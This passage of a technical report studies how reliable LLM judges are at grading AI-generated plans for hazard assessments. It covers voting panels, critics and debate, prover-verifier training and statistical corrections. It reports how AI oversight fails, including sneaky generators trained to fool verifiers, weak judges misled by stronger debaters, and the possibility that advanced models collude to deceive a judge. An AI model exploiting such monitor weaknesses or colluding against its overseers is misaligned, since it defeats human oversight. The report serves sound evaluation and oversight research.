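The search produced 12 prompts. One has the judge check whether each "therefore" follows, and another has it look for a counterexample to each lemma, a smaller result that the main proof depends on. A third makes silent repair explicit by telling the judge to fix the proof and reject it if it needed specific changes. GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of the 140 errors using all the prompts together, compared with 108 using only the strictest one.

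Single prompts rejected up to 37% of sound proofs, so rejecting every proof that any of the 12 prompts faulted would exclude too many sound ones. Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search for a set of prompts that would also accept sound proofs. The resulting ensemble calls the same judge 12 times. Five calls use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven use specialised prompts that check, for example, whether each theorem applies or whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asked. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

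On the ProofBench set, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, putting it slightly above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Merging the prompts into one long prompt gave about the same results as an ordinary prompt, and running the best single prompt 12 times also fell short of the ensemble. RAND found that splitting a rubric into weighted criteria made judges less accurate, but this ensemble doesn't divide the grading that way, since each call judges the whole proof.

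The ensemble did not always close the gap in missed errors. On IMO-GradingBench, another of the three sets, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble missed 14% of flawed proofs, while GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting missed 5%. The 14% may also understate how often the small judge misses errors, because the set includes the 200 proofs used to develop the prompts.

The improvement carried over to the three open models for which nobody had tuned the prompts, but there is less evidence that the judges found the right errors. Naik and colleagues checked only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's 140 error labels by hand, and another model decided whether a judge's objection matched the label. (The balanced accuracies don't depend on these labels, because human graders had decided which proofs were sound.)

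All the proofs were also answers to Olympiad problems. A protocol may depend on a fact that the judge has never learned and that no prompt can supply. Separate prompts for missing steps, wrong order, inconsistent quantities and silent repairs would be a reasonable way to start checking plans, but they would need their own test.

### Majority votes and vetoes

Another way to use several verdicts is to have different models vote. Under a majority rule, the panel rejects an output if more than half of the judges do. Under a minority veto, fewer rejections are enough.

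Suppose that each of five judges catches 25% of flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 4% of sound ones. If their verdicts on flawed outputs are independent, the chance that at least one judge rejects a flawed output is

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

The chance that at least three do is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10%

A majority vote would catch fewer errors than a single judge, because these judges usually accept flawed outputs and voting amplifies that tendency.

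Now suppose the judges share blind spots. None of them can detect the error in 70 of every 100 flawed outputs. Each judge catches 25 of the other 30, independently of the other judges, so its catch rate is still 25%. The table compares the two cases. The last column assumes that false alarms are independent.

| Rejections needed | Flawed outputs caught, independent judges | Flawed outputs caught, shared blind spots | Sound outputs rejected |
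|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 10% | 29% | 0.1% |
| Two of five | 37% | 30% | 1.5% |
| One of five | 76% | 30% | 18% |

When judges share blind spots, no voting rule can catch more than 30% of the errors. Requiring one rejection instead of two barely raises the catch rate but increases false alarms about twelvefold.

Real panels resemble the second case more than the first. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students and then judge one another's feedback. Experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from five of the models, and labels for a sixth already existed. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

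A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A veto by any four of the 14 judges caught 30.9% and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. If each judge had independently caught 25%, a majority would have caught about 4%. The much higher actual figure means that the judges tended to reject, and to miss, the same pieces of feedback.

Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was better at catching errors than the whole panel. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. Its balanced accuracy was about 69%, compared with 63% for the four-vote veto. An assessor should therefore compare any panel with its best member before paying for the others.

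How a panel counts missing verdicts can also change its results. A missing verdict works like a rejection if the panel requires a fixed number of acceptances, and like an acceptance if it requires a fixed number of rejections. In Jain and colleagues' data, 9.7% of verdicts were initially missing or unusable.

### Choosing judges that make different mistakes

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that a panel's size matters less than how correlated its members' errors are. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err on the same outputs. The paper's beta-binomial model treats some outputs as harder than others for every judge.

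For the five judges above, with ρ set to 0.5 for flawed outputs, this model gives a catch rate of 23% for a majority vote and 46% for a veto by any one judge. The veto would still help, but it would catch far fewer flawed outputs than the 76% expected from independent judges. Correlations may be high in practice. In Iyengar's experiment, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, about twice the share expected if the judges were independent.

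Judges from different developers don't necessarily make different mistakes. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 to decide whether answers met specific requirements. GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% of the items and Claude passed 63.5%, but both passed 52.8%. Claude therefore rejected almost nothing that GPT-5.4 passed, so letting it veto GPT-5.4's passes would have changed very few verdicts. Gemini was the strictest and passed 41.7%. The benchmark treats the majority verdict as a stable measurement, though the majority can be consistently wrong.

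An assessor can use a test set that experts have already labelled to decide whether to add another judge to a panel. The useful figures are the number of flawed outputs that the panel misses but the new judge rejects for the right reason, and the number of sound outputs that the panel accepts but the new judge rejects.

Giving the judges different information may reduce their shared mistakes more than choosing different models does. For the itinerary, one judge could have the timetable, another could have the station maps with walking times, and a third could run a script that recalculates the connections, much as running a program exposes faults that reading it misses. This is a reasonable extension of the results on sources, but none of these studies tested such a panel.

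The assessor also needs labelled outputs to decide how many rejections count as a veto. Jain and colleagues used expert labels to choose four. With 14 possible thresholds, the one that performs best on a small test set may do so by chance, so the assessor should choose the threshold on one part of the labelled set and measure its error rates on another.

If a low threshold causes too many false alarms, a single rejection can send the output to an expert instead of deciding the grade. Suppose a generator writes 100 plans, 10 of them flawed, and the assessor uses the five hypothetical judges above. If the judges are independent, the expert would review about 24 plans, including about 8 of the 10 flawed ones. If the judges share blind spots, the expert would review about 20 plans, including only 3 of the flawed ones, because the panel would unanimously accept the other 7.

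## Adding a stronger critic

A judge that overlooks an error may still recognise it once another model has pointed it out. For example, if a critic objects that the third train in an itinerary leaves four minutes before the second one arrives, the judge only has to compare two times. Finding an error is usually harder than confirming it, so it makes sense for the critic to be a stronger model than the judge.

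In the simplest version, the critic comments once and the judge decides. In a debate, two models argue with each other before the judge decides. Researchers study both as forms of scalable oversight, which means helping people or weaker models supervise stronger ones.

### Early results

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries and showed the criticisms to human reviewers. When the writer of a summary had deliberately hidden a flaw in it, reviewers found the flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but their own summaries were harder to criticise. The results also suggested that a model can sometimes detect that a summary is flawed without saying what is wrong.

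*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's CriticGPT on programs written by ChatGPT, into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. But it also invented bugs, and critics that made more claims both caught more real bugs and invented more fake ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

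*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) used weaker models as judges instead of people. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for different answers to a question, and the judge picked one. Debate helped when the question was about an article that only the debaters could see, because they could quote from it, but giving the judge the article worked better. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave it little or no advantage over answering alone.

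The debates did offer some protection against a confident but mistaken model. When a single adviser chose which answer to defend, it convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge accepted the adviser's wrong choices much less often and its right choices slightly less often.

### Five pairs of models

The most relevant of these results is the discouraging one, because an assessor's judge usually sees the whole plan. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) returned to this case with newer models. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer and defended it to a weaker judge. In the debates, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic. It read the answer, decided whether to agree and gave its reasons, so it never had to argue against an answer it thought was right.

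The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. Programs were checked against hidden tests, and puzzle answers against the correct grid.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judges by macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for the verdict "right" and one for the verdict "wrong". Each score is

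F1 = 2 × answers correctly given the verdict / (answers that deserve it + answers given it)

The invented judge near the start of this report, which graded 100 procedures, has an F1 of 2 × 32 / (64 + 41), or 61%, for rejection and 2 × 27 / (36 + 59), or 57%, for acceptance. Its macro-F1 is therefore 59%. A judge that accepted all 100 procedures would have a macro-F1 of only 26%.

The table gives percentages, except for the last column, which gives the change in percentage points. The miss and false alarm rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published shares of all verdicts.

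| Strong model / judge | Task | Solve rates | Wrong answers accepted, without / with critic | Right answers rejected, without / with critic | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61 / 29 | 70 / 47 | 4 / 1 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63 / 13 | 49 / 22 | 1 / 0 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74 / 65 | 61 / 33 | 5 / 5 | +14.0 |
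| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68 / 59 | 42 / 42 | 7 / 5 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65 / 52 | 38 / 43 | 16 / 12 | −0.2 |

In the first three pairings, the critic raised the judge's catch rate by 23 to 28 percentage points without causing more false alarms. In the other two, the change in macro-F1 was small enough to be due to chance. Even where the critic helped, the judges accepted between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers.

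Part of the gain depended on the prompt. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and verify the answer independently. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's performance without a critic improved, and the critic's benefit fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The same change made the gpt-oss-20B judge worse.

The comparison without a critic also differs from ordinary grading, because the judge had read the proposer's defence of its answer. An assessor would more often give the judge only the answer. Compared with giving the judge only the answer, adding the critic's first message lowered the miss rate by 35 points for the Qwen3.5-35B judge and by about 20 for Gemini 3 Flash, but raised it by 8.5 points for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting many right answers to puzzles it could not solve, and the critic's message mainly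 led it to accept them. Its macro-F1 rose by 14 points even though it missed more errors.

The critic's first message provided nearly all of the benefit. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of answers whether or not it saw the later exchanges. For the Claude pairing, a full debate cost about $1.55 per puzzle, compared with $0.76 for a single criticism and $0.43 for judging the answer alone. An assessor who only needs a verdict can therefore leave out the rebuttals.

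### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and if the judge checks the criticism instead of repeating it.

The first condition compares the critic with the judge reading the answer alone. In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage did not predict where debate would work. The critic's lead over the judge did vary. The critic did slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and less than one point better in the smaller Qwen pairing, so those critics had almost nothing to add.

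One programming problem shows how a critic can help. The program had to build a tree, a branching structure in which every point except the first hangs from another. The sizes of all its branches had to add up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program also accepted 3 and 4. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge retraced the examples in the problem statement, tried one trivial case and approved the program. The critic then explained why the true minimum was higher than the one the program used. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, tested a total of 3 for three points, and rejected the program.

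In another problem, the gpt-oss-20B judge rejected a valid criticism. The program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct answer was 1. The critic said that the program failed on zero, although it misstated the number the program printed. The judge replied with a table of checks in which it claimed that the program handled zero as a special case. The program contained no such case, but the judge approved it with a stated confidence of 99%.

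To see how common this was, Elasky and colleagues had a Claude Opus model review the judges' correct verdicts and record whether each judge had checked anything itself. The gpt-oss-20B judge did so in 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 31% after a full debate. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67% to 53%. The judges in the other three pairings checked in at least 88% of cases in both conditions. No person verified these reviews, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

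Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. In each pairing, either both conditions held or both failed, so the experiment cannot show whether one would be enough. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the same work, the researchers say they don't know whether the results carry over to tasks such as planning experiments, where no program can grade the answer.

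The results also suggest that the weak judge may be unnecessary. Where the critic helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's own, so using the critic's verdict directly would have been about as accurate. Similarly, when Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, macro-F1 without a critic rose from 69% to 81%, while the score with a critic stayed at about 83%. An assessor with access to a stronger model should therefore test it as a judge before setting up a debate. A separate judge is more useful if the assessor doesn't fully trust the stronger model, or if that model often invents objections.

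Invented objections were rare for the puzzles but more common for code. Critics rejected correct programs in 3% to 11% of all programming debates. In one case, the critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that reduced a counter, and reported the wrong result. It repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. Running the program would have shown that it was correct, but the judge had no way to run it.

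### When the gap between models widens

A critic may help less when the judge is much weaker than the models it supervises. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They treated a debate as a game that the judge wins by choosing the right side and the debaters win by misleading it. If the judge's rating at this game is J and the debaters' rating is D, the judge's chance of winning is

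1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

The judge has a 50% chance when the ratings are equal. Its chance falls to about 24% if its rating is 200 points lower, and to about 9% if it is 400 points lower.

These ratings measure skill at the debate game. Engels and colleagues compared them with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. Two other sets gave similar results, while on a fourth, general ability made little difference to either role.

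They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which would supervise a stronger one still, and so on. The whole chain fails if any step does. For debate, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% when the final model was 400 points above the first in general ability, and it was lower for stronger final models. A gap of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model's responses about ten times out of eleven.

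The estimate comes from ratings fitted to simple debates, so it is only a rough guide. It also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### When the best critic is the model being tested

In a hazard assessment, the generator may be the most capable model available. The strongest possible critic is then another copy of it or a closely related model, which probably makes many of the same mistakes. If the generator wrongly lists the 14:10 as running on Sundays, its copy will probably make the same mistake and approve the itinerary.

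In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the proposer and the critic were always the same model. The published figures imply that the critics approved between 22% and 53% of the proposers' wrong answers, and that Opus 4.6 approved about half. In the cases reviewed, critics that approved a wrong answer had nearly always accepted the proposer's approach and used that same approach to check the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar trouble judging its own answers in *JudgeBench*.

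Trial debates in mathematics had the same problem. In one, the proposer wrongly answered 300 to a problem about sharing candy among 25 students, and the critic called the reasoning sound. In another, the answer was right, but it depended on a claim that neither the proposer nor the critic had properly justified. Such a gap may not matter if only the final answer counts, but it could be a critical error in a plan.

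A critic's approval is therefore weak evidence that a plan will work, especially if the critic is related to the generator. A specific objection is more useful, because someone else can check it. This suggests several ways to use a critic when no independent model is as strong as the generator:

- The assessor can try critics from other model families, even if they solve fewer tasks than the generator. The figure to compare is how many expert-marked errors each critic names that the judge misses by itself. A weaker critic that makes different mistakes may add more than a copy of the generator.
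- The critic can have material that the generator did not have, such as a timetable, a data sheet or a tool for running calculations. This may expose a false belief that the two models share.
- Each objection should name one step, the suspected fault and a check that would settle the question. The judge should report the result of that check before it gives a verdict. If a script can do the check, the assessor doesn't have to rely on the judge to do it.
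- If neither the judge nor a script can settle an objection, an expert should. Reviewing one claim about one step takes less time than reading the whole plan, though the expert will never see the errors that the critic missed.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge on a small labelled sample of the intended task before using them. The assessor first compares the critic's verdicts with those of the judge working alone, then reads some of the judge's responses to see whether it checks the critic's objections. For hazard grading, the assessor should also compare catch rates with and without the critic, because the Opus 4.5 judge improved overall with a critic but missed more errors. The sample must include the generator's natural errors, since a critic that is a copy of the generator might easily find seeded errors but miss natural ones that it would make itself.

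A detailed criticism of a hazardous plan may also show how to correct its errors, so the assessor has to restrict access to the critic's comments as carefully as to the plan.

### Training a generator to write checkable solutions

Another way to help a weak judge is to make the solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this by training generators and a small judge together. They rewarded a "helpful" generator for correct solutions that the judge accepted and a "sneaky" one for wrong solutions that fooled it. They then retrained the judge to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and repeated the process.

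The judge became harder to fool. People with limited time became better at checking the helpful generator's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky generator's, so the same process can also produce more convincing errors. Retraining the judge is essential because a generator can learn to get wrong answers past a fixed judge, as in Zhou's experiment.

This training makes the generator less accurate, an effect that Kirchner and colleagues called the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful generator in the original study solved 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80%. In Kim and Lee's own version of the experiment, which used different models, the figures were 22.3% and 57.0%.

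Kim and Lee avoided most of this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learned only to get the right answer, and a translator then learned to rewrite each solution in a form that a small judge could check, while keeping the solver's answer. Together, the two models solved 56.9% of the problems, almost as many as the solver alone. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also note that their version of the original method did not let the generator reason before writing its solution, which may have caused part of that method's larger loss.

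Neither method is ready for capability assessments. Training the generator to write more clearly would change the model the assessor wants to measure, and a loss of 20 points would make it look much less capable than it is. A translator leaves the generator unchanged, but Kim and Lee checked only that the final answer stayed the same, and that check would not work for a plan. If the generator left out a necessary step and the translator added it, the judge would approve a plan the generator had not written.

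An assessor could instead ask the generator to list the facts and calculations that each step depends on. For the itinerary, the generator would give the timetable entry for every train, which a judge or a script could look up. None of these studies tested such a prompt on plans, and it might change the quality of the plans as well as their clarity, so the assessor would need to compare expert grades for plans written with and without it.

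## Estimating capability from an imperfect judge's verdicts

References, prompts and critics reduce a judge's mistakes but don't remove them, so the share of outputs it accepts rarely equals the share that work. Suppose a generator writes 200 plans, of which 20 (10%) are sound and 180 contain a critical error, and the judge accepts 95% of the sound plans and catches 50% of the flawed ones. It then accepts 19 sound plans and 90 flawed ones. An assessor who trusted these verdicts would report that 109 of the 200 plans, or 54.5%, work.

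### Correcting the accepted share

If the assessor knows how often the judge errs, simple algebra recovers the true share. The judge accepts the sound plans that it doesn't wrongly reject and the flawed plans that it misses:

accepted share = true share × (1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − true share) × miss rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (accepted share − miss rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

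In the example, this is (0.545 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50 − 0.05) = 0.045 / 0.45, or 10%.

The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models.

The denominator is Youden's J, which equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts sound and flawed outputs equally often. J equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1, which is why *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by balanced accuracy when the aim is to estimate a share. The judge in the example has a balanced accuracy of 72.5% and a J of 0.45. Dividing by 0.45 more than doubles any error in the numerator, so a one-point error in the accepted share becomes a 2.2-point error in the estimate.

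The two error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of expert labels, and that adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues approximate the variance of the corrected share (the square of its standard error) by

[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − t)² × m(1 − m)/n₀ + t² × f(1 − f)/n₁] / J²

Here, a is the accepted share among n plans, t is the corrected share, m is the miss rate measured on n₀ flawed outputs, and f is the false alarm rate measured on n₁ sound ones. When most plans are flawed, the miss rate matters far more than the false alarm rate, so most of the labels should go to flawed outputs.

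Suppose experts had measured the judge's rates on 100 flawed and 40 sound outputs. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues use, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of sound plans would run from 0% to 35%. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of further plans, the interval would only narrow to 0% to 29%. The assessor could instead do without the judge and have the experts grade 140 of the generator's plans, drawn at random. If they found 14 sound ones, the interval would be about 6% to 16%.

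A more accurate judge can reverse this comparison, and Lee and colleagues derive how accurate it must be. If 10% of the plans are sound and the judge is equally accurate on sound and flawed plans, it must be right about 93% of the time before the corrected estimate becomes more precise than the experts' own. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, treating people's votes as correct. None was accurate enough to improve on the estimate from human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges.

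### When the judge loses ground

Now suppose that a new generator also writes 200 plans and that 10% of them are sound, but its errors are subtler. The judge still accepts 19 of the 20 sound plans, but it now catches only 20% of the flawed ones and accepts the other 144. The accepted share rises from 54.5% to 81.5%. If the assessor corrects it with the old error rates, the result is

(0.815 − 0.50) / 0.45 = 70%

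The generator has not improved, but its measured capability has risen from 10% to 70%. The correction increases the false gain from 27 points in the raw verdicts to 60 points. With the correct miss rate of 80%, the formula gives 0.015 / 0.15, which is 10% again.

Zhou and colleagues measured a larger drop, from 68% to 17%, between two generators graded by the same judge. A gradual decline would be even harder to recognise. If the catch rate fell from 50% to 40%, 30% and 20% over four generations of models, the old correction would give estimates of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, which would look like steady progress.

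The verdicts alone cannot reveal the mistake, because a judge with the old error rates would also accept 163 plans, 133 sound and 30 flawed, from a generator whose plans worked 70% of the time. The formula gives an impossible result, above 100%, only if the catch rate falls below 5%.

An assessor can tell these two explanations apart with a small expert check. About 12% of the accepted plans work if the generator is no better, and about 82% work if it has improved. The assessor could have experts read ten accepted plans and conclude that the improvement is real if at least five work. This rule would be wrong less than 1% of the time under either explanation.

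Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid if the share of sound outputs changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. They warn that the length or style of the responses could change those rates. A new generator's responses may differ in length, style and the kinds of errors they contain.

A judge's error rates sometimes differ greatly between generators. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured J separately for two generators, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could be due to chance. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both generators, one of the comparisons put the wrong generator ahead with high confidence.

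In a simulation where the judge's J was 0.3 for one generator and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared error rates was worse than not correcting. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J for each generator and reporting the difference. The error rates may differ even if the confidence interval for that difference includes zero, because a small test can easily miss a real difference.

Two other papers address the same risk. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tests whether a calibration transfers to a new model before applying it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and has a version for judges whose accuracy varies by type of output. If the assessor knows only a range for the error rates, the estimate should also be a range. For the new generator, a miss rate between 50% and 80% would put the true share between 10% and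 70%, a range too wide to support a decision.

### Which way the estimate errs

Missed errors make a generator look more capable than it is, and false alarms make it look less capable. The two cancel out when

true share = miss rate / (miss rate + false alarm rate)

For the original judge, that point is 0.50 / 0.55, or about 91%. The raw accepted share is too high for generators below that level and too low for those above it.

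In a safety assessment, overestimating a model's capability is a more cautious mistake than underestimating it. A developer who wrongly believes that a model can write working plans may add unnecessary safeguards or delay a release, but either does less harm than releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

However, an estimate that is always too high stops being useful as a warning. The original judge accepts 50% of plans even if none of them work, and 95% if all of them do. If a developer had decided to add safeguards once the judge accepted 50% of a generator's plans, every generator would trigger them, including one whose plans never work.

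The same judge also understates progress. If its error rates stay the same, a 10-point rise in the true share raises the accepted share by only 4.5 points. At a catch rate of 20%, the increase is only 1.5 points, so a rise in the true share from 10% to 70% would move the accepted share only from 81.5% to 90.5%. The trend in raw verdicts can therefore be flat even though capability is growing. It can also rise steeply if the judge gets worse at catching errors.

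False alarms are more dangerous because they can hide a real capability, especially if the judge's reference or rubric omits valid approaches that the generator uses. Suppose a third generator writes 200 plans, of which 60 are sound. Twenty of the sound plans use familiar approaches, and the judge accepts 19 of them. The other 40 use unusual approaches, and the judge accepts only 8. The judge catches half of the 140 flawed plans, as it did originally, and accepts the other 70.

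The judge accepts 97 of the third generator's plans, or 48.5%. This is fewer than it accepted from the original generator, even though the third generator is three times as capable. The old correction gives (0.485 − 0.50) / 0.45, or about −3%. Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at 0% and 100%. An assessor who did the same with this estimate would report a 0% success rate for a generator whose true rate is 30%.

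A result below zero should prompt a check, but it doesn't prove that the error rates have changed. With only 200 plans, the accepted share varies by chance, and a generator with a true share of 10% would give a slightly negative result about one time in ten.

### A lenient judge as a first filter

An assessor can avoid the correction by having experts read every plan that the judge accepts. The judge then works only as a filter, and leniency helps because a lenient judge rejects few sound plans. For the original generator, the experts would read 109 plans instead of 200 and find 19 of the 20 sound ones.

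This works well for testing whether a generator can write a working plan at all, because a few plans confirmed by the experts are enough to show that it can, no matter how many flawed ones the judge let through.

A lenient judge can also help to rule a capability out. Because it accepts nearly every sound plan, the true share cannot be much higher than the accepted share:

true share ≤ accepted share / (1 − false alarm rate)

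If a judge with a 5% false alarm rate accepted only 6 of 200 plans, at most about 3.2% of the plans would be sound, whatever the judge's miss rate (ignoring chance variation). If it accepted 109, up to 57% could be sound, which doesn't rule out much.

One objection to using a judge this way is that it saves less work as generators improve. When the catch rate falls to 20%, the experts have to read 163 of the 200 plans to find the same 19 sound ones.

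A more serious problem is that the experts remove every flawed plan the judge accepted but never see the sound plans it rejected. Any remaining error therefore makes the estimate too low, which is the dangerous direction. For the third generator, the experts would read 97 plans, find 27 sound ones and report 13.5%, less than half the true share of 30%. The limit on the true share fails for the same reason if the assessor measured the judge's false alarm rate only on familiar plans. That rate is 5% on familiar plans but 55% on the third generator's plans.

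A filter therefore needs a check on what it rejects, but UK AISI checked only the accepted petunia plans.

### How much expert time a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues ask how many expert labels a judge can replace if the estimate must be unbiased. They analyse prediction-powered inference, in which the judge grades every output and experts grade a random sample. The assessor takes the share of all outputs the judge accepted, then adds the experts' acceptance rate on the sample minus the judge's.

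Suppose experts grade 60 of the second generator's plans and accept 6, while the judge accepted 49 of the same plans. The difference is −43/60, or about −71.7 percentage points, so the estimate is 81.5% − 71.7%, or about 10%. Because the experts graded the second generator's own plans, the method doesn't depend on the judge's old error rates.

A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the experts' verdicts poorly. Dorner and colleagues prove that, in their setting, no unbiased method is more precise than this version. Compared with using the experts' verdicts alone, it can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts. If ρ is 0.5, the reduction is at most 25%, however many outputs the judge grades.

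They then show that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, a judge can save at most half of the expert labels. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Experts and judge both give accept-or-reject verdicts, and the experts' verdicts count as the truth.
- The assessor chooses the outputs for expert grading at random, with the same chance for each.
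- The estimate has to be unbiased, and it uses only the verdicts, not the content of the tasks.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at the task.

The last condition is meant to describe a frontier model with a judge no better than the model, and it is why the limit is so low. If a model succeeds 80% of the time, a judge that accepted every output would agree with the experts 80% of the time. A judge that agrees with them no more often than that has not shown much ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

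Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in practice. On the exam questions in MMLU, judges saved less than half of the labels, except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, even the strongest model they tried saved less than half when judging the weakest. Using a judge's stated probabilities instead of plain verdicts increased the savings, but they did not exceed the limit for models stronger than the judge. On yes-or-no questions, a judge that makes every mistake a better model makes can save at most one label in nine.

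The 200 plans don't meet the last condition, because the generator succeeds only 10% of the time and the judge agrees with the experts 54.5% of the time. The limit of one half therefore doesn't apply, but the general limit of ρ² does. It works out as

ρ² = J² × [true share × (1 − true share)] / [accepted share × (1 − accepted share)]

For the original generator, this is about 0.07, so the judge saves at most 7% of the expert labels. For the second generator, it saves about 1%. The judge becomes nearly useless for saving expert labels long before its accepted share shows a problem.

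Larger savings are possible if judging is much easier than doing the task, or if there is enough data to train a specialised judge. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports a cost 14 times lower than labelling every output, with labels for only 5% of them. But a smaller labelled sample would give the same precision as the method, and the paper did not use that as its baseline. It also measured how well the method ranked five systems, and ranking systems that differ widely takes far fewer labels than estimating how often one of them succeeds.

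### Checking rejected plans as well as accepted ones

The limit in Dorner and colleagues also assumes that every output has the same chance of being checked. An assessor can do somewhat better by using the verdicts to decide which plans the experts read. After the judge has graded everything, the assessor draws one random sample from the accepted plans and another from the rejected ones. Experts grade both without knowing the verdicts, and the assessor weights the results by the size of each group:

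true share = accepted share × share of accepted plans that work + rejected share × share of rejected plans that work

Suppose the experts have time to check 60 plans. If precision were the only aim, the best split for the original generator would be about 49 accepted and 11 rejected plans, because most of the uncertainty is about the accepted ones. But if none of those 11 were sound, the 91 plans that the judge rejected could still include up to 20 sound ones at 95% confidence, as many sound plans as the generator wrote in total. If the experts checked 20 rejected plans and found none sound, that limit would fall to 11.

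A split of 40 accepted and 20 rejected plans is a reasonable compromise. The table shows this split for the three generators above and for the one that has really improved. The expert results are expected counts, rounded to whole numbers.

| Generator | Plans that work | Judge accepts | Old correction | Sound plans found: 40 accepted / 20 rejected | Estimate from expert checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
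| Original | 10% | 54.5% | 10% | 7 / 0 | 10% |
| Subtler errors | 10% | 81.5% | 70% | 5 / 1 | 11% |
| Really improved | 70% | 81.5% | 70% | 33 / 4 | 71% |
| Unusual routes | 30% | 48.5% | −3% | 11 / 6 | 29% |

The checks give roughly the right answer for all four generators without using the old error rates. They also show how the judge's performance has changed. For the generator with subtler errors, 35 of the 40 accepted plans checked are flawed, which implies about 143 flawed plans among all 163 accepted. Of the 20 rejected plans checked, 19 are flawed, which implies about 35 among all 37 rejected. The judge therefore catches about 35 of 178 flawed plans, or 20%.

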